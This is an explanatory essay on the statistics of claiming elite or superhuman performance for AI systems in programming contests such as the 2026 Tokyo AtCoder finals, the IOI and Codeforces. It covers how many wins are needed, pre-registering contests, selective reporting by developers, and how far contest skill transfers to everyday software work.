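OpenAI's system won both finals it entered in Tokyo in 2026. A competitor equal to a dominant champion would do that a quarter of the time, so two wins alone can't prove that the system is better than every person. They are more than enough to show that it outperforms nearly all rated programmers. How many contests a developer needs depends on the claim, the choice of human opponent, and whether the developer also reports its failures.

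### Elite level

A claim of elite level starts with a percentile. On the 2024 Codeforces histogram, a rating of 2,400 is slightly above the 99th percentile. To support "better than 99% of active users", the lower end of a system's 95% interval has to be above 2,400. If the system averages m, its per-contest spread is s and the threshold is t, this takes about

n = (2s / (m − t))²

contests. With a spread of 500 points, a system that averages 3,000 needs three contests, one that averages 2,600 needs 25, and one that averages 2,450 needs 400. Three results are too few to estimate the spread, so even the first system should enter more than that.

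The interval accounts for luck but not bias, so a cautious reader also subtracts the largest plausible bias from its lower end. For Google's Deep Think, the lower end was about 3,260, assuming a standard error of 100. Subtracting 300 points for a possible speed advantage leaves 2,960, still far above 2,400, so the claim still holds.

Placings can support the same claim without a Codeforces rating. Sakana AI calculated a virtual rating of 2,592 for ALE-Agent on AtCoder's separate heuristic scale. Even the worst earlier placing that CNews reported, 53rd, was in roughly the top 6% in a series that attracts about 1,000 people per contest.

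### Level with the best

For this claim, the system's rating interval has to overlap the ratings of the top few humans. Deep Think's interval of 3,260 to 3,650 contains nine of the ten ratings on the main Codeforces leaderboard from spring 2026. OpenAI's o3 doesn't meet this requirement. Even with a spread of 500 points, the upper end of its interval from 12 contests is about 3,010, and tenth place was 3,431 at the time.

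After only a few contests, a system's confidence interval can overlap the top human ratings even if its average is well below them. Suppose a system averages 2,900 with a standard deviation of 500. After two contests, its interval extends to about 3,600 and includes most of the top ten ratings. After 50 contests, the interval ends near 3,040 and includes none of them.

The remedy is to decide beforehand how large a difference still counts as "level", and to collect enough results to rule out anything larger. Suppose the limit is 100 rating points, a difference at which the stronger side finishes ahead 64% of the time. If the system and a human enter the same contests and each finishes ahead in half of them, it takes about 55 contests before the 95% interval for the system's chance of finishing ahead fits between 36% and 64%. With 16 contests, split evenly, the interval runs from 25% to 75%,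 so either side could still be almost 200 points stronger.

### Counting wins

To be superhuman in contests, a system has to beat the best human entrant in contests that both entered, often enough to exclude even odds. If the two are equally strong and the contests are independent, the system wins five out of five with a probability of 0.5^5, or 3.1%. That is below the conventional limit of 5%. Four out of four would happen 6.3% of the time, which is too often. (A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% at each end, so it takes six straight wins, at 1.6%.)

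Five wins out of five show only that the system is the favourite. Showing that it wins at least 90% of the time takes 29 wins out of 29, because a system with exactly a 90% chance of winning would manage that 4.7% of the time (0.9^29), just under the usual 5% threshold. With 28 wins out of 28, the probability is 5.2%, which is just over it.

One loss raises both requirements. An equal competitor would win at least four contests out of five 18.8% of the time, so the system needs seven out of eight instead, which an equal would match or beat 3.5% of the time. A system with a 90% chance of winning each contest would win at least 28 out of 29 about 20% of the time, so the second requirement rises to 45 wins out of 46.

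| Winning chance to exceed | Contests with no loss | With one loss | With two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 75% | 11 | 18 | 23 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |

A system that is better than the best human can still fail to win five contests in a row. If its true chance of beating that person is 75% per contest, it would win all five only 24% of the time. If the chance is 60%, which corresponds to a lead of about 70 rating points, a developer would have to plan for roughly 150 contests to have an 80% chance of ruling out even odds.

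Two wins out of two rule out only win chances below 22%. Comparing the system with one person problem by problem adds little, because only problems that exactly one of them solved favour either side. The Tokyo algorithm final had two such problems, C and E, and the system solved both while the human runner-up solved neither. If each had been equally likely to go either way, the system would have taken both a quarter of the time, the same as its chance of winning two evenly matched contests. The stronger evidence from Tokyo is that the other eleven finalists also missed both problems.

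### Same contests, same system, named in advance

A small number of results is stronger evidence when the system and the human face the same problems. A comparison of ratings includes the error in the human's rating, about ±168 points, which does not shrink when the developer tests its system more. A shared contest removes that error and much of the luck in how hard the problems are.

The choice of tasks can still favour either the model or the human contestants. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) gave GPT-5.5 three IOI tasks, 81 times each. Its mean scores were about 67, 31 and 25 out of 100. It scored above the average contestant on one task and below on the other two, and it scored below the average gold medallist on all three. A test with only one of these tasks could have put the model above or below the average contestant,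 depending on the task. The model also had to submit a single program per run without feedback, while the contestants could resubmit after seeing their partial scores.

How much a contest shows also depends on the difficulty of its problems. At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, systems from Google and OpenAI each solved five of six problems. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, those five were all significantly easier than the hardest problem that AlphaProof, an earlier AI system, had solved, and the sixth was significantly harder. Any system whose ability fell in that gap would have scored the same. Several contests with different mixes of difficulty would separate such systems better than one.

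The system, including its prompt, also has to be fixed before the test. In Alarifi and Alam's study, the mean score on one task ranged from about 58 to 79 depending on the prompt's wording. A developer who tries nine wordings and reports the best one has chosen the system after seeing its score. Ficek and colleagues avoided this by using the 2025 olympiad to choose their model, number format and selection method, then running the resulting system once on the 2026 problems before those were public.

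Keeping a system unchanged for long is hard to justify when models improve quickly. At one contest a week, 29 contests take more than half a year. OpenAI's system took less time than that to go from failing most of the Tokyo problems to solving them all. Five or six wins are a more realistic goal.

Naming the contests in advance prevents a developer from stopping when the record happens to look good. Suppose a system exactly level with the best human keeps entering contests, and its developer claims superhuman performance as soon as the record meets the requirement in the first row of the table. The developer will make this false claim by the fifth contest 3.1% of the time, by the eighth 5.1% and by the eleventh 6.3%. Continuing from five contests to eleven therefore doubles the chance of a false claim, even though every announced figure is correct. Publishing the list of contests beforehand,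 with the system's version and computing budget, prevents this. Contests that the developer skips should then count as losses.

### Announcing only the good results

A run of wins is weak evidence if losses would have gone unreported. Suppose a system has a 20% chance of winning any given contest, enters 25 of them privately, and its developer announces only the wins. The developer will have at least five wins to announce 58% of the time, and the public will then see a perfect record of five or more wins.

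The same happens when several developers compete for attention. If eight companies each had a system exactly level with the best human and each entered two contests, there would be a 90% chance that at least one company's system beat that human in both.

AI systems outscored every human in five of six prominent live contests between summer 2025 and August 2026. A system with an even chance of doing so in each contest would do at least that well 11% of the time. Adding two less celebrated results from 2025, OpenAI's sixth place at the IOI and ALE-Agent's 21st place in a May contest, makes the record five out of eight, and the same system would do at least that well 36% of the time. The change shows how much the impression depends on which results are listed. These figures pool different systems and different fields of competitors, so they do not measure any one system.

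The mathematician Terence Tao made a related point about the 2025 mathematics olympiad, in a thread that Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) reproduces. Tao imagined a team leader who submits only the best of six students' solutions to each problem, or who quietly withdraws the team when no solution is good enough. The students would still have written everything themselves, but their success rate would look very different. Tao wrote that he would not comment on self-reported results whose methods the developers had not disclosed in advance.

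Choosing the best solution and withdrawing after a failure are different problems, though. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren't Impressed* compares the first, known as "best-of-n", to students who work separately and then submit only their strongest answer. If a system makes that choice by itself during the contest, the choice is part of how the system works. Nvidia's system picked ten programs per round before it saw any of their scores. Such a system has more resources than one person, but its result is real and it could produce it again. Withdrawing after a failure happens outside the contest and makes the published record false.

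Mowshowitz accepted Tao's objections but thought they changed little. He argued that almost all school pupils would score zero even with most of these advantages, and that AI systems can also run many attempts in parallel in real use. He is right about claims of elite level, because extra time or a choice among six answers would not lift an ordinary pupil to a gold medal. Tao's objections matter for claims to be superhuman, which depend on the order of competitors near the top, because these advantages can easily reverse that order.

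### Three meanings of "the best human"

Developers and journalists use "the best human" to mean a particular person, whoever finishes first on the day, or all the entrants combined. A system needs a different rating for each meaning.

Benq led the ten people on the main Codeforces leaderboard from spring 2026 with a rating of 3,792. A system with that rating would have an even chance against Benq, but it would need about 3,990 to have an even chance of finishing ahead of all ten, because one of the other nine may do better than Benq on any given day. A system rated between those two numbers would be the favourite against each person individually but would still finish behind at least one of them in most contests.

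The combined standard counts a problem as solved if any of the ten people solved it. On a problem with a true difficulty of 3,900, Benq would have a 35% chance of success, but the chance that at least one of the ten would solve it is 78% if they all tried and their successes were independent. A system would need a rating of about 4,120 to match that 78%. On a problem with a difficulty of 3,500, it would need a rating above 5,000, because the ten would almost never all fail.

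At the Tokyo algorithm final, two of the three standards gave the same score. No finalist solved a problem that the runner-up had missed, so the combined score of all 12 was the runner-up's 4,300 points. The system scored 8,300, which beat both standards. The combined standard is arguably fairer for a system that runs many attempts at once, because it counts 84 hours of human thought (12 people for seven hours each), although a real team would also have shared ideas.

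Ficek and colleagues compare their system with Xu Qiwen, who won the 2026 IOI. Xu called his second day a comeback, according to Global Times, so someone picking the best contestant after the first day would probably have picked someone else. They do not report the contestants' combined score, which would count every subtask that at least one contestant solved. That score cannot be lower than Xu's and is probably much higher, so the result meets the second standard, but it is unclear whether it meets the third.

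Naming the person to beat prevents anyone from changing the standard afterwards, but that person has to compete. Identifying the best human online is harder still, because someone near the top of an unsupervised contest may have used an AI assistant, a problem that onsite finals avoid. Yao expects such help to be less useful than it sounds, because contestants who rely on AI without the underlying skill tend to lose rating under time limits and penalties.

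A superhuman claim can also depend on which contestants are included. To rate Solvita, Li, Tian and colleagues removed unrated contestants before inserting their system into the standings. That is sensible for calculating a rating, but it would exclude a newcomer who won the round from the comparison.

### Two readings of the 2026 record

After the Tokyo finals, Understanding AI wrote that this was "probably the last time humans had a realistic shot" at beating top AI models in a programming competition. The trend supports that view, with OpenAI's systems rising from the 49th percentile at the IOI in 2024 to the 98th in 2025. The Decoder quotes OpenAI's Borys Minaiev as saying that, in tests on earlier contests, the 2026 system typically solved everything in under an hour. The task in the heuristic final was chosen to favour humans, but no finalist won the 600,000 yen prize for finishing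 first and beating the AI system. Psyho, who had beaten OpenAI's model the year before, observed that the systems used to either find a solution quickly or fail completely, but no longer do.

This is a forecast, and a stronger claim than superhuman performance. If there are 20 more finals over the next ten years, AI systems would need a 96.6% chance of winning each one for winning all of them to be more likely than not. Showing this by counting wins would take 87 wins in a row. The forecast therefore has to rely on the trend and the size of the margins. Both are good reasons, because the systems improve every six months, much faster than the strongest people do.

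The opposing view is that ratings and single events are still too loosely controlled to show that humans will no longer win. Zheng, Dong and colleagues, whose experiments moved models' ratings by hundreds of points, conclude that direct comparisons are unreliable unless everyone uses and reports the same settings. This is a strong reason not to rank DeepSeek's 3,471 above Google's 3,455. It hardly affects the Tokyo result, which involved no rating, and OpenAI's system was much stronger than the models they tested.

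Doubts about the Tokyo contest have to rest on other reasons. OpenAI sponsored the event, the match was an exhibition, and the company has not published the computing power it used. None of this shows that the contest was unfair, since AtCoder set and judged the problems, but independent researchers cannot repeat the run. Other systems have a more mixed record. When Sakana AI announced its own victory in January 2026, it wrote that AI "does not always rival or surpass top humans". At least one of Nvidia's five later runs on the 2026 olympiad problems also scored below Xu.

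The first reading is more likely for OpenAI's strongest system on the kind of problem AtCoder sets. A system only slightly better than its opponents would rarely solve two problems that 12 finalists missed and also win a two-day task by a margin equal to days of human work. These results still need to be repeated, which would not be hard. AtCoder already lets Sakana AI's agent compete in its heuristic contests in real time, under special permission. If OpenAI named one version of its system, entered it in the next six of AtCoder's hardest algorithm contests on the same terms, and beat the best entrant in all six, that would settle the question for that field.

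### From contests to coding in general

A system that passed all of these tests would be superhuman at contests. Showing that it was superhuman at coding would also take evidence from other kinds of programming work, though many people would make that claim from the contest results alone.

A contest problem comes with a complete specification, and hidden tests determine what counts as correct. Alarifi and Alam also included the grading rules in their prompts so that the model would not aim for the wrong goal. A professional programmer often starts with a request such as "make the export faster", from someone who has not decided which export, how fast, or what may break. The programmer then has to work out what to build, and a contest score doesn't measure that ability.

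Contestants also start with an empty file. The backspace problem described earlier takes about 25 lines, and nobody else's code depends on them. A change to a large program has to fit with thousands of files that other people wrote, some of them undocumented. The hard part may be finding the few lines that need changing and knowing what else relies on them.

Competitive programming ratings don't measure how easy code is to maintain. Nobody reads a contest program again after the judge accepts it, so an unreadable solution earns the same points as a clear one. In a product that lasts ten years, other people will have to correct and extend the code many times. A programmer who works quickly but leaves code that is hard to change can therefore cost a company more than a slower colleague.

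Contests also provide unusually good feedback, which the winning systems depend on. At the IOI, the judge returns a partial score for every subtask. On the 2025 problems, Ficek and colleagues' larger general model rose from 344 points after its first round of submissions to 502 after its fifth, because each round started from the scores of the last. On problems from the university finals, where the judge returns only pass or fail, the same model went from 9.0 to 9.6 problems out of 12 and stopped improving after two rounds. Ficek and colleagues think binary feedback gives the model less to work with, though this may not be the only reason. Many software tasks provide even less feedback, such as a vague user complaint three weeks later, which is of little help in choosing among 200 candidate programs.

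High contest scores can also come from training on contest problems. Ficek and colleagues at Nvidia trained a small model, with 3 billion parameters active at a time, on solutions to 22,000 of them. Its score for a single attempt at the 2025 olympiad problems rose from 21.7% to 48.5%, passing the 45.5% scored by Nvidia's much larger general-purpose model. The small model probably did not also overtake the larger one at every other programming task. The researchers tested it only on contest problems and warn that their findings "may not generalize beyond competitive programming".

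There are good reasons to expect some contest skill to transfer to other programming. If OpenAI's systems are as general as the company says, the models that win contests are also ones people use for other work. Heuristic contests are closer to industry than algorithm contests, since many of their tasks come from routing, scheduling and production planning. A programmer who can invent fast algorithms is also useful on large projects that need them.

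The evidence on long software tasks is much thinner than the contest record, and it concerns other systems. Sakana AI cited reports by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as showing that the newest models handle tasks that take people several hours. That is progress beyond short puzzles, but it shows how long a task a model can finish, not whether the model does it better than the best programmer. The Tokyo system's model was comparable to GPT-5.6 but had extra computing power during the contest, so GPT-5.6's results on software tasks would describe only part of that system.

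A fair test of the wider claim would resemble a live contest. The organisers would take real requests from several software projects, chosen before anyone had tried them, and give each one to the system and to a strong programmer who knows the project. Maintainers would judge the results without knowing who wrote which, and judge them again some months later, after others had built on the code. As in a contest, the system would need to win five out of five to rule out even odds and 29 out of 29 to show a 90% chance of winning, but each result would take months instead of an afternoon.
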